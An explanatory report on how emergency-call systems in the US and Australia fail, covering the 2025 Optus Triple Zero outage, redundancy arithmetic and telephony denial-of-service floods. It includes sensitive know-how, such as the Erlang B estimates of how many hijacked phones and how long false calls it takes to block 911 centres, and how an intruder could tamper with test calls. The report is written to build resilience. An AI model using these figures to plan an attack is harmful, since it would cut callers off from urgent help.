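# Emergency communications resilience against AI-accelerated cyberattacks

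## How an emergency call reaches help, and where it can fail

An emergency call system is the chain of telephone networks, call centres, software, radios and crews that turns a call to a short number (911 in the United States, 999 in Britain, 000 in Australia) into help at the right address. The American system has no single owner. Its more than 6,000 call centres, which US documents call public safety answering points (PSAPs), take an estimated 240 million calls a year, according to KFF Health News' *The Nation's 911 System Is on the Brink of Its Own Emergency*. Outages are common. In a February 2024 survey by the National Emergency Number Association, the professional body for 911, and a company that sells call-centre technology, more than three-quarters of centres reported an outage in the previous twelve months. Both organisations have an interest in upgrades, so the exact share is open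 to some doubt, but at least eight states had outages in 2024.

An emergency call system is resilient if people still get help when part of the chain fails. A cut cable, a bad configuration change and a deliberate attack can all break the same link, so accidents are useful evidence about attacks. Accidents show which fallbacks work and how long staff take to switch to them.

### From the phone to the call centre

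When someone collapses at home and a relative dials 911 on a mobile phone, the call first needs a charged phone, a signal and a working carrier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, requires them to pass on every 911 call, even if the caller isn't a subscriber. A phone with no contract can therefore reach help, but the call-taker can't ring it back if the line drops. Carriers must also send the caller's number, the location of the cell tower and an estimate of the phone's location.

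When a carrier's network fails, a call can be lost before it reaches the emergency system. On 22 February 2024, an outage of AT&T's mobile network across the United States blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and more than 25,000 calls to 911 centres failed, according to FCC figures reported in Data Center Dynamics' *FCC details damage of AT&T's February network outage*. AT&T blamed an incorrect process during a network expansion and ruled out a cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024) describes how the effects varied by location. In Charlotte, North Carolina, some AT&T customers briefly couldn't reach 911 while the centre kept receiving calls normally, so a centre can appear to its staff to be working even when part of the public can't reach it. In Prince William County, Virginia, calls from AT&T phones got through but without location information.

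Officials and news outlets suggested substitutes that day, often without mentioning their limits. Fewer than 30% of US households had a landline as well as mobile service. About 47% of 911 centres couldn't receive texts. WhatsApp doesn't connect to emergency services, and Zoom sends a 911 call to the centre for the user's registered address, which may be in a different town from the caller.

If the carrier is working, its switch hands the call to the emergency network. In the older US design, described in *9-1-1 DDoS* (Guri, Mirsky and Elovici, 2016), a special telephone switch called the selective router looks up the caller in a routing table and connects the call to the centre for that area. The centre then gets the caller's details from a shared location database. Mobile calls have traditionally been routed by cell tower. Tech Brew's *How does 911 call routing work?* (2024) explains that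 the centre tied to the nearest tower may not be the closest one to the caller. When it isn't, the call-taker has to transfer the call, which takes time. Routing by the phone's own position is fairly recent. If the caller's number is lost on the way, the network sends the call to a preset centre, which the State of Connecticut's *Glossary of Terms* calls default routing.

Overload at this stage has different effects depending on where it happens. If every line from the carrier to the router is in use, the network tries a second router, if there is one, and otherwise drops the call. If the lines from the router to the centre are full, the call overflows to another centre or the caller gets a busy signal. If a line is free but no call-taker is, the phone just rings. These differences can help an engineer locate the overload, but the caller knows only that nobody is answering.

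The same network carries landline, mobile, internet and in-vehicle calls, as Cal OES's *Chapter II System Description* (2022) sets out for California, so a fault here can shut out people whatever phone they use. Nebraska had such a fault on 31 August 2023, when two cable cuts stopped the separate signalling messages that telephone networks use to set up calls, according to the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Order Issuing Findings and Closing Investigation* (2025). People could still phone a neighbour on the same local exchange, but 911 calls had to leave the exchange, so callers heard a busy signal for more than ten hours.

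Lumen, the company that ran the network, took about an hour and a half to notify the call centres. In the meantime, some centres were still receiving some calls and couldn't be sure whether their systems were working. In Dawson County the ordinary office lines were dead too. Dispatchers there used RapidSOS, a separate service that locates mobile callers, to see who had tried to get through, then called them back using their own mobile phones. This improvised method did reach callers. Nebraska was then partway through the move to Next Generation 911 (NG911), which replaces the older telephone-based network with one that uses internet technology.

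### From the call centre to the hospital

The call-taker needs power, a phone line, enough colleagues and, in most places, computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software that records a call, shows which crews are free and sends them the details. Connecticut's definition covers anything from a simple display to a program that picks the crew and alerts it. When only CAD fails, the caller may notice nothing at first, because a person still answers, writes the address on paper and reads it out over the radio. Working this way is slower, and the delay grows with the number of calls waiting. Call volume alone can also overwhelm a centre. During the Maui fires of August 2023, dispatchers handled more than 4,500 calls and texts in a day, compared with about 400 normally.

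Barmann (2026), in *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons*, reports that CAD screens in Oakland, California, froze with an error message at about 8:30 p.m. on 21 October 2026 and that calls stopped arriving. About 75 minutes passed before calls went to the Alameda County Sheriff's dispatchers. Switching from a failed system to a backup like this is called failover, and it can be automatic or manual. Oakland's police dispatchers moved to the fire dispatch centre and the sheriff's centre, and officers answered only Priority One calls. Cutting back to the most urgent work is a form of degraded mode, a planned way of providing the essential service with fewer tools. Dispatching by paper and radio is the classic example.

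The Oakland 911 outage came from damaged lines rather than a software fault. Both the fibre-optic and copper lines were damaged, and police were investigating a possible crime (KTVU, *Oakland 911 disruption*, 2026). Phone lines, internet and computer-aided dispatch (CAD) all failed together (Police1, *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues*, 2026), and the city's non-emergency 311 number had the same problem. CAD and internet were back by Thursday evening, but phones were still affected (Russell and Kirkwood, *Oakland police computer-aided dispatch back online but phone service still down*, 2026). Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables a system and its backup together, so having both copper and fibre did not keep the service running.

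Next the dispatcher has to reach a crew, by voice radio or through a computer in the vehicle, which often depends on a mobile network. The AT&T outage also hit FirstNet, the network AT&T runs for police, fire and ambulance services. Charlotte's in-car police computers were down for about an hour, and MedStar, a healthcare provider in Fort Worth, Texas, lost contact with its field units and went back to dispatching by radio. This worked because the radio didn't depend on AT&T, and public safety experts afterwards urged agencies to keep their own radio systems. The caller has already been promised help by this stage, so a failure looks to them like a slow ambulance.

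The ambulance crew needs the address, a route and a hospital that can take the patient. The hospital depends on computers for records, test results and scans. When the computers go down, staff follow downtime procedures, the hospital's rules for giving care without them. If the hospital can't safely take more patients, crews drive to other hospitals, which is called ambulance diversion, and the family may notice only that the journey is longer. Health services also depend on 911 themselves. When Massachusetts lost 911 for about two hours on 18 June 2024, the Boston health system Mass General Brigham had to tell its clinics and smaller practices how to find their ten-digit emergency numbers. It now plans to keep those numbers next to the phones.

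### Flaws, attacks and what attackers want

An attack on software usually starts with a flaw, a mistake that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not intend. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch ready. Once a patch comes out, defenders race to install it before attackers write exploits for systems that still lack it. Defenders can lose this race even when every flaw has a patch, because their remediation capacity, the number of flaws an organisation can fix in a given time, is limited. A call centre that can't patch in time may choose isolation, which means cutting a vital system off from other networks while it keeps working.

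Some attacks work without exploiting a flaw. Telephony denial of service (TDoS) floods a phone service with calls so that genuine callers can't get through, and every call in the flood can be technically valid.

TDoS is an attack on availability, meaning that it stops a service from working. Such an attack can cause a caller irreversible harm within minutes. Data theft, such as copying a dispatch centre's call records, may leave every phone and screen running, and it harms the people in those records over months or years. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's systems so that attackers can demand payment, is primarily an attack on availability, though many gangs also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it.

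Defences against data theft and loss of service can conflict. Encrypting stored records protects them from theft but does nothing to keep a phone line open. Blocking all doubtful traffic is sensible for a records database but risky for an emergency line. According to the state 911 department, a firewall (a network traffic filter) meant to keep hackers out caused the Massachusetts outage. About 7 million people lost 911 service, and officials told them to call ordinary phone numbers or pull the red fire-alarm boxes in the street.

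### What a second route is worth

The standard protection against all of these failures is redundancy, a second route that takes over when the first breaks, though how much it helps depends on one assumption.

A call route that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a second route is equally reliable and the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at once is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Callers would then lose both routes for about 32 seconds a year.

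If one failure in ten has a shared cause that takes out both routes, and those failures last as long as the others, they leave callers without any route for a tenth of 8.8 hours, or about 53 minutes. Independent failures that happen to overlap add less than half a minute. The total is a hundred times what it would be if all failures were independent, although neither route is less reliable. In general, if each route is down for a fraction *u* of the year and a share *b* of that downtime has a shared cause, both are down for *bu* + ((1 − *b*)*u*)² of the year. The first term is much larger unless *b* is tiny. A third route doesn't help if the shared cause takes that one out too.

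The usual target for 911 is "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Two routes that are each available 99.9% of the time can together meet that target only if fewer than one failure in a hundred has a shared cause. Lumen guaranteed Nebraska five nines, but the commission counted at least 15 hours of interruption in the year to August 2024, or about 99.8% availability.

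The August 2023 outage came closest to bad luck. A contractor cut the cable on one route in Minneapolis, and about 30 hours later, with that cable still broken, another contractor cut the other route in Omaha. Lumen's witness, Drew Groff, confirmed that the company repairs services that are down before it repairs failed backups. That order is reasonable day to day, but it means a broken backup can wait, unnoticed by callers, until the main route fails.

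The other two outages happened because redundant links shared a point of failure that nobody had noticed. In April 2024, a boring machine working on a utility pole cut a single cable and took down 911 service in parts of three states. Both directions of a fibre ring had shared one path for 11 years, since a repair that was meant to be temporary. In July 2024, four signalling links failed together. They used different circuits and equipment, but all four ran through one building in Houston, which lost mains power around the time of Hurricane Beryl and ran out of backup power about 31 hours later.

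Lumen argued that it had appropriate redundancy in 2023 and that outside parties had caused the cuts. It also said the emergency network itself had kept running, since each break came between the point where Lumen collected calls and the gateway into that network. Brian Rosen, the commission's expert, answered that this makes no difference to people who can't get through, which seems right. More tellingly, Lumen admitted that it observed failover only when something broke or during planned maintenance, and never switched off part of the live network to see whether the backup took over. Groff said regular tests of that kind "would not be practical". Without them or a physical audit, Lumen could not know its own *b*.

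This arithmetic assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker can choose when they happen. An attacker can also make routes fail together that would otherwise fail independently. If both routes run the same software, one exploit can take down both. While exploits are scarce and expensive, that risk stays small, and defenders may have time to patch a flaw before anyone uses it. AI is now making flaws much quicker and cheaper to find. It therefore matters which safeguards along a call's path, from the second cable to the paper form, rely on attackers finding flaws slowly.

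## Australia, 2025: a firewall upgrade blocks emergency calls

When someone calls 000 (Triple Zero), Australia's emergency number, their carrier has to deliver the call to Telstra, the country's largest carrier. Telstra's operators answer it and transfer the caller to the state police, fire or ambulance service. On 18 September 2025 Optus, the second-largest carrier, failed to deliver about three-quarters of the emergency calls that passed through one part of its network. Nearly all came from South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. The failure lasted almost 14 hours. Ordinary calls kept working, and Optus understood the problem only when an ambulance service contacted it.

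Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company NBN, and published it that December. The telecommunications society TelSoc reprinted a detailed account of the review's findings from the trade newsletter CommsDay.

### Half of a safe procedure

Optus had contracted Nokia to do network operations work, and Nokia's engineers were upgrading 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well. The 16th, at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia, affected a gateway that carried voice calls, including emergency calls.

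Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said in iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade* that engineers normally divert calls to another part of the core network, lock the equipment behind the firewall and then do the upgrade. The Regency Park firewall was of a type that didn't need diversion or locking, and Nokia had upgraded six like it without either, the latest on 4 September. Either approach would have been safe, but at Regency Park Nokia locked the gateway without diverting calls.

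An Optus engineer who had doubts about the procedure chose to lock the gateway "to err on the side of caution", checked with a colleague and approved the plan on 15 September. Some network engineers had missed the planning meetings. The change request included an instruction to lock the gateway but no clear instruction to divert the calls first. On 17 September, Nokia's operations centre in Chennai picked a method document from 2022 that left out the diversion, although engineers had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three Nokia reviewers approved it. Nokia told Optus the work would go ahead that night and got no reply.

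Nokia also rated the change as urgent and "no impact", so it did not get a deeper engineering review. Nobody had flagged the equipment as high risk, so the board of senior staff that examines dangerous changes did not review it either. Nokia split the job over two nights, locking the gateway on the first and leaving the upgrade for the second. Doing the job in a single session would have locked the gateway for about six hours.

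Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway followed the approved procedure correctly, and that Schott never asked why the wrong document and the low risk rating had seemed right at the time. The blog post is more convincing on the planning errors. Three reviewers overlooked the same missing step, which suggests that the documents made it easy to miss, and sacking people would not correct the documents. Schott makes a stronger case about what happened after the alarms started.

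### Thirteen hours of warnings

Nokia locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Emergency calls were failing by 12:17 a.m., according to a situation report compiled six days later by the Department of Infrastructure, which oversees Triple Zero policy. An alert fired within minutes, but Nokia's engineers assumed that the planned work had triggered it. A second alert fired about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the firewall job was the cause, but nobody investigated. The engineers then ran checks to confirm that the change had worked, but didn't notice that call failure rates were rising.

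Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a failure concentrated in a few states was hard to see. Two days after the outage, Rue had gone further and said that the company didn't specifically monitor the carriage of emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Telstra told a Senate inquiry that its own monitoring had shown nothing unusual, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

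Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025, or about 40,000 a day, so Telstra would expect around 23,000 in 14 hours. The 455 calls that Optus lost were about 2% of that, and a dip that small, spread over a night and a morning, is easy to miss in ordinary variation. A call that never arrives also leaves no record at the receiving end, which engineers call a silent failure.

At 10:13 a.m. the first of five customers contacted Optus to say they couldn't reach Triple Zero. All five described the fault accurately, and one asked about buying a new handset. The call-centre operators were working from a script about immediate danger and passed none of the reports on.

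Optus placed test calls to Triple Zero only after the South Australian ambulance service notified it at 1:31 p.m. It declared a major incident at 1:51, told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20, and had emergency calls working again within minutes. The last of the five customers called at 2:11, twenty minutes after the declaration, but that report led to no action either.

Optus then understated the damage. It emailed the government at 2:45 p.m., but to the wrong address, the department later told senators. A follow-up seven minutes later reported normal service and perhaps 10 affected calls, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*. Schott thought Optus's central crisis team should have taken over that evening, as the scale became clear. One of the company's crisis manuals was more than 40 pages long, and Schott doubted anyone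 would read it in a crisis.

### Counting the calls and the deaths

The review's final count is 605 attempted emergency calls. Of these, 84 connected by another path inside Optus, 66 connected through the networks of Telstra or TPG (the third carrier, which trades as Vodafone), and 455 never connected. Some news reports wrongly give 605 as the number of failed calls.

Some earlier figures were higher. Optus raised its first estimate of 10 calls to 624, then added seven on 22 September, for a total of 631. It said 480 of these had failed. The seven callers had dialled between 12:17 and 12:30 a.m., before the time Optus had given for the start of the upgrade. Australian rules require a carrier to check on everyone whose emergency call fails in a significant outage. Because Optus had the start time wrong, nobody had checked on those seven people four days after their calls.

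Reported death tolls range from two to four, partly because the reports come from different stages of the investigation. The department's situation report covered an eight-week-old boy and a 68-year-old woman in South Australia, a 74-year-old man in Western Australia, and a fourth person whose death might be connected. By then, according to iTnews' *Latest News*, South Australian police thought the outage was unlikely to have caused the baby's death, since a relative had managed to call Triple Zero. The Daily Aus' *Optus faces inquiry on Triple Zero outage linked to deaths* gives a toll of three, possibly because it leaves out the baby. Schott's review linked two deaths to the outage, and The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* still gave that figure in September 2026, before coroners had finished their work.

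A death linked to a failed emergency call was not necessarily caused by it. A coroner has to determine whether an ambulance would have arrived in time, and sometimes even the order of events is unclear. On 24 September 2025, six days after the Optus outage and in an unrelated incident, a Triple Zero call from a TPG customer's phone in New South Wales failed, and a person died. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) says that the department couldn't establish who had called, or whether they called before or after the death.

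### Why the phones stayed with Optus

Those 455 callers should have been able to use another network. Under a rule called emergency camp-on, a phone that can't make an emergency call on its own carrier's network should use any other network within reach, which in much of Australia means Telstra or Vodafone. Only 66 calls, about one in nine, went through this way.

A phone decides whether its network is available mainly by checking for a radio signal. If the carrier's tower is transmitting, the phone tries that carrier first. On 18 September Optus's towers were transmitting normally, but the fault was deeper in the network, where phones couldn't detect it. Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones registered with a backup gateway. An emergency call needs a fresh registration each time, so each one failed at the locked gateway. The phone then had to choose between another Optus gateway, another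 carrier and an older radio technology.

Laboratory tests cited in the review found that phones behaved differently depending on their make and how the network failed. If the network rejected the call within ten seconds, an Apple phone usually tried a second address and often got through. If the network didn't respond at all, the phone began searching after 10 to 12 seconds for a 3G signal, although Australian carriers had shut down 3G in 2024. Some phones then found another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones often tried several things at once, but they too could take 40 to 60 seconds to connect. In an emergency, many people would hang up and redial rather than wait that long on a silent phone.

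Schott's main suspect was a timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Other Australian carriers set it between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had cut its own from 600 seconds to 10 so that some Google Pixel 6A phones, which couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, could retry sooner. That fix may have made another emergency-call fault worse, but the evidence is fairly thin. Although the timer was the only significant difference the review found between Optus and its rivals, the rivals didn't have the same gateway failure that day, so nobody knows how their customers' phones would have behaved. Optus has gone back to 600 seconds and is studying the handsets with the University of Technology Sydney.

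One remedy for phones that stay connected to a broken network is "wilting", in which the carrier switches off its own towers so that phones search for another network. Since 1 November 2025, Australian carriers have had to wilt their towers when their core network fails. Australia's communications regulator, in advice included in the department's situation report, doubted that the rule would have covered this case. Everything except Triple Zero seemed to be working, so wilting would have cut off every Optus customer in the affected states. Optus also didn't know that anything was wrong.

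TPG and Telstra had detected no network outage, and investigators traced the failed TPG call to out-of-date software on a Samsung phone. Further testing led Telstra to report in October 2025 that some older Samsung models might not reach Triple Zero over Vodafone's network if both Telstra and Optus were down. The fault affected 71 models. According to iTnews' *Samsung*, about 1.6 million phones had received a software update that fixed it, another 98,000 still needed the update, and 11 models couldn't receive it. Carriers told the department that they would have to block about 49,000 phones.

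### Recommendations, regulators and the court

Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. According to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*, they include better upgrade processes and an end to parts of the company working separately. The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review* also lists stronger controls, a way for call-centre staff to escalate warnings, and better customer information about how long an emergency call can take to connect. Schott wanted customers to test their own phones and contact Optus if in doubt, but noted that carriers have a legal duty to minimise non-genuine calls. Schott also suggested that Optus treat Nokia more as a partner, partly because poor morale in the offshore teams may discourage staff from questioning a mistake.

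Optus's chairman promised that staff would face financial penalties and, in some cases, dismissal. The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure* reported that by May 2026 the company had expanded its automated call testing and set up a team to monitor Triple Zero calls constantly.

Much of the official response had already been recommended after the previous Optus outage, in November 2023, when the whole network failed and 2,145 people couldn't reach Triple Zero. A government review published in March 2024 recommended testing camp-on and appointing a Triple Zero Custodian to oversee the entire service. iTnews' *ACMA cracks down on mobile 000 'camp-on' failures* reports that the regulator's testing rules followed nearly 18 months later. The Custodian is now established in law as an office within the department, and the University of Technology Sydney runs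 a national centre for testing handsets.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates carriers, took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court on 30 July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the handover point with Telstra. Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the total could reach about A$251 million. Optus paid more than A$12 million over the 2023 outage.

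In its September 2026 report, the Senate inquiry committee asked the government to consider moving the central answering service from Telstra to a public authority. It also called for compulsory roaming between carriers, a reliable way to text Triple Zero, network reliability standards and automatic compensation. Labor senators opposed the roaming proposal, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry to finish. Neither public ownership nor roaming addresses the Optus failure very well. Telstra's answering service worked on 18 September, so the missing calls would not have reached a public operator either. Roaming helps when a phone can detect that its own network is unavailable, and most of these phones did not. It would help more in a general outage such as Telstra's in July 2026, which affected more than 600 emergency calls according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces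 multiple investigations after nationwide outage*.

The law on camp-on is still unsettled. The department told senators in its *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* that the law already required these calls to move to another network. In June 2026 the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman was still asking the government to clarify what mobile carriers must do (*Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review*, 2026). The difficulty is that the law puts the duty on carriers, while much of the decision to switch networks happens in software that phone makers write.

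### If it had been an attack

The Optus failure on 18 September was an accident, but an intruder with administrator access at Optus or Nokia could have locked the same gateway with the same result. The intruder could also have shortened the timer, or acted during planned maintenance, when engineers expect alarms and tend to dismiss them. Leaving ordinary calls working would have delayed discovery, as it did in the accident.

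Peer review, risk ratings and the senior change board would not have stopped an intruder, because they catch only changes that someone submits for review. They are still worth having because accidents are common. The weaknesses that stretched the outage to 14 hours, such as the national totals and the call-centre script, would have prolonged an outage caused by an attack just as much.

Automatic test calls would have caught both. A test phone in each region dials the emergency number on a schedule, and an alarm sounds if the call fails. The test detects a failure whatever its cause, so it works as well for a flaw newly found by an AI system as for a missing step in a manual. If test calls had failed as often as the public's, three times in four, one call would have missed the fault one time in four, and three calls one time in 64. At one call every five minutes, Optus would very probably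 have known by about 12:35 a.m. The order to unlock the gateway came 49 minutes after the ambulance service's warning, so at the same pace callers could have had Triple Zero back before 1:30 a.m.

That estimate treats each call as independent, but a given phone probably behaves the same way every time, so the tests need several makes of phone. Twenty phones dialling every five minutes would make 5,760 calls a day, a seventh as many as the public makes, and Telstra's operators couldn't reasonably answer them all. Most could end at an automatic answering point where Optus hands calls to Telstra. That would have been enough to detect this fault, which lay before that point. A few would still have to reach an operator to test the rest of the route.

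An attacker inside the network could also tamper with the tests by altering the network's dashboards, or by recognising the test phones and letting their calls through. It is therefore safer for another organisation to own the phones and the alarm, and to change the phones' numbers from time to time. Failure counts for each state would also have exposed the accident, but they come from the carrier's own systems, which an intruder may control. Customers' complaints are harder for an intruder to suppress, and on 18 September they were accurate. But they began ten hours after the first failed call, and Optus needed someone at the call centre with the authority to pass them on.

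## Flooding emergency lines with false calls

In the Optus outage, calls failed before they reached an operator. Telephony denial of service (TDoS) can block calls even when every part of the chain is working, because false calls take up all the lines or all the call-takers. The attack needs no flaw in the call centre, whose job is to answer whoever dials. MS-ISAC (2017), a cyber-defence organisation for US state and local governments, explains that the attack succeeds once every line is busy, and that attackers have launched short floods and demanded payment to stop. Other floods are accidents, such as those caused by a botched text-message scam.

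Flooding an emergency line doesn't require software. Police in Colorado Springs arrested a man accused of calling 911 more than 280 times, according to *Colo. Man Accused of Calling 911 Nearly 300 Times Arrested After Standoff* (2026). The FCC's *911 Call-Forwarding Requirements for Non-Service-Initialized Phones* (2015) cites a child in Tennessee whose calls in a single night nearly stopped a centre from taking real ones.

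### How many calls it takes

Telephone engineers use the Erlang B formula to estimate how many callers get a busy signal. *N* is the number of call-takers. *A* is the load on them, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average call length in hours. The unit of load is the erlang, and one erlang is enough to keep one call-taker busy without a break. The share of calls blocked, *B*, is

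*B* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) ÷ (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ/*N*!)

where *N*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, so 5! is 120. The terms after the division sign are the relative chances that nobody is busy, that one call-taker is busy, that two are, and so on. The term before it is the chance that all of them are.

A centre with five call-takers that gets 20 genuine two-minute calls an hour has a load of 20 × 2/60, or 0.67 erlangs. The formula puts the chance of a busy signal at 0.0011 ÷ 1.95, or about 0.06%, which means one blocked caller roughly every four days. If the centre also gets 600 false two-minute calls an hour, the load rises to 620 × 2/60, or 20.7 erlangs, and the chance of a busy signal rises to about 31,400 ÷ 40,700, or 77%. About 15 of the 20 genuine callers each hour then can't get through on a given attempt. The centre would need 31 call-takers to get back under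 one blocked call in a hundred, the standard set by the National Emergency Number Association (NENA).

The length of the false calls matters as much as their number. If call-takers recognise each one and hang up after six seconds, the same 600 calls add only one erlang, and the centre blocks about 2% of callers. Attackers therefore try to keep false calls active for as long as possible, according to the FBI's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations*.

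The formula assumes that blocked callers do not call back. In an emergency they redial, which gives each of them more chances to get through but also adds to the load. The formula also leaves out waiting queues, which turn some busy signals into delays.

### The 2016 simulation

Guri and colleagues did a much more detailed version of this calculation for North Carolina, using a 2008 survey of the state's 911 network. Their model had 20 selective routers, 188 call centres and 775 call-taker positions, which handled about 23,000 calls a day. They simulated the busiest hour, with every position staffed. They assumed that a call-taker needs six seconds to spot a false call, and that a blocked caller tries again 85% of the time, after about 20 seconds on average. The false calls came from mobile phones that malware had taken over.

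With 6,000 such phones, about 20% of landline callers and 50% of mobile callers gave up after four or five attempts. The 6,000 phones equal about 0.07% of the state's population (the paper misprints the figure as 0.0006%). People who did get through had called three times on average. In Charlotte, whose centres had no waiting queue and no lines set aside for landlines, about 80% of callers never reached anyone. With 50,000 phones, nearly 90% of mobile callers across the state failed to get through. In a rougher national model, with one router per state and estimated call volumes for 27 states, 200,000 phones made a third of all US callers give up.

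The simulation assumes full staffing and call takers who recognize a false call in six seconds, so a real attack of that size could do more damage. But it also assumes that no carrier steps in to stop the calls. The researchers tested their malware only on a small mobile network, and nobody has tried anything like this on a real 911 system. The figure of 6,000 is best read as a rough estimate, in the thousands.

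*DDoS Attacks on 9-1-1 Emergency Services*, the researchers' 2021 journal version, keeps the same headline figure. Federal rules still required carriers to pass on every wireless 911 call in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *911 Service*, and that duty is central to the researchers' argument. NG911 can reroute calls more flexibly than the network they modelled, which helps with overflow.

Carriers have also started to certify callers' numbers electronically, though the FCC (2026) notes that networks not based on internet technology leave a gap in the system. In July the FCC (2026) proposed tighter entry rules for its robocall database, and companies the FCC removes from it lose access to US phone networks. These measures should reduce robocalls from disreputable providers, but they do much less to stop calls from a hijacked phone, which has a genuine number and a reputable carrier.

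### Arizona, 2016, and Texas, 2024

Weeks after the study appeared, an 18-year-old in Arizona shared a web link that made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly. According to Morris (2016), *iOS Flaw Fuels Teen's Accidental Attack on 911 Emergency Systems*, people clicked it 1,849 times, and the centre in the city of Surprise received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. The sheriff's office said the centre was in "immediate danger of losing service to their switches." According to the BBC's *Teen hacker 'accidentally' causes 911 attack*, the teenager had hoped Apple would pay for a report of iPhone bugs, and said he had linked to the wrong version of the code by mistake.

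The BBC also reported thousands of bogus calls. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Teen Sentenced After 911 Call System Computer Tampering* gives a lower count of more than 300 hang-up calls to four agencies over three days. This figure is probably more accurate because it comes from the prosecutors after the case had ended. The teenager pleaded guilty to one count of computer tampering and was sentenced to three years' probation. The flaw was in the callers' iPhones, so staff at the call centre in Surprise could not fix it.

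A flood of robocalls in Texas affected far more agencies. On Sunday 4 August 2024, the calls hit the 911 system run by the Capital Area Council of Governments (CAPCOG), which serves 31 call centres in ten counties around Austin. At least 21 agencies had problems, according to Talk1370's *Sunday's regional 911 issues caused by telephony denial of service attack*. Austin's 911 calls more than tripled, and calls to Round Rock and the Travis County sheriff rose by more than 1,000%, according to CAPCOG's *CAECD Board of Managers Summary Minutes* (2024). Some calls advertised a website and others were silent. Dispatchers had trouble hearing real callers, location data went missing and some calls rolled over to other centres. AT&T's technicians traced and blocked the robocalls, and service returned to normal at about 8 p.m., roughly seven hours after CAPCOG learned of the problem.

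CAPCOG's account of the motive changed. In its first statement, quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Issues with Central Texas 911 lines caused by 'random attack'*, CAPCOG called the flood random but also said its purpose was to overload 911. Ten days later, its emergency communications director told the board that the attack was not deliberate and described automated calling that constantly searches for numbers to use. The later account fits the calls better because they advertised a website, which someone trying to block 911 would have little reason to do.

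The director also said the flood had not denied any actual 911 calls, whereas FOX 7 Austin reported that some people couldn't reach 911. Both could be partly right. In the five-person centre above, a 1,000% rise means 200 extra calls an hour. If each one lasts two minutes, the centre blocks 44% of callers, but if staff drop each one after ten seconds, it blocks less than 1%. Short, obviously false calls may therefore have kept few people from getting through, even at the worst-hit centres. However, audio and location data also failed, and callers couldn't really reach 911 if nobody could hear them.

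Having a backup line helped Hays County. Its staff forwarded calls there when the county lost its normal 911 route for almost seven hours, according to the San Marcos Record's *Regional outage caused 911 issue over weekend*. Centres with newer call-handling equipment had no trouble, though CAPCOG's minutes don't include the reason.

### What AI could change

AI could make floods of false calls worse in two ways. The first is by helping attackers hijack more phones. The Arizona link relied on a flaw in iPhones, and AI is making software flaws easier to find. If this is also true of phone software, attackers will be able to infect a few thousand phones more easily than they could in 2016.

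The other is through synthetic callers that can hold a conversation. Guri and colleagues assumed that staff would dismiss each false call in six seconds, which depends on the calls being easy to recognise, and they noted that recorded or synthesised speech would slow call-takers down. In the worked example, one two-minute call takes up as much of a call-taker's time as 20 calls dismissed in six seconds each.

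Good evidence shows that synthetic voices can fool dispatchers. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, describes "swatters", people who report invented emergencies to provoke a large police response, using AI-generated voices and sound effects to make their calls believable. APCO International, the association of call-centre professionals, says in a 2026 report that centres increasingly have to handle cyber deception and a physical emergency response at once. But these are cases of deception by individual calls. The floods of calls in Arizona and Texas show no sign of AI, and there is still no evidence for a flood of synthetic callers that can hold a conversation.

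StateScoop's *911 systems face increasing outages and cyberattacks, report says* covers a 2025 survey in which call centres reported more flooding attacks, and most said they were unprepared. Carbyne, which sells 911 technology, ran the survey with NENA's help. The reported increase doesn't show whether AI caused any of it.

A believable false call can also take up a response crew. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, advises that when a call seems suspicious, the safest course is often to send responders anyway and tell them about the doubts. That is sensible for one call, but doing it for dozens at once would leave the area without crews even if every call were answered. An FBI notice of August 2026 lists warning signs such as vague or changing answers and a serious incident that only one person reports. Both signs become less useful as synthetic callers become more consistent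 and cheaper to run in large numbers.

### Defences and what they cost

The defences below come mostly from Guri and colleagues, who simulated only the first two.

| Defence | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on repeated 911 calls, built into the phone | Stops false calls before they use any line | Phone makers must put it where malware can't switch it off; it could catch a frightened person redialling |
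| Queue that puts callers with reliable identifiers first | Known subscribers wait less | Needs a long queue, and a third of North Carolina's centres had none; callers without a subscription wait longest |
| Blocklist of offending phones | Cuts off repeat callers | The owner of an infected phone can't get help; fails if the phone hides its identity |
| Test of human presence, such as a key press | Filters out simple automated calls | Delays everyone and may defeat an injured caller; the flood can still fill the network |
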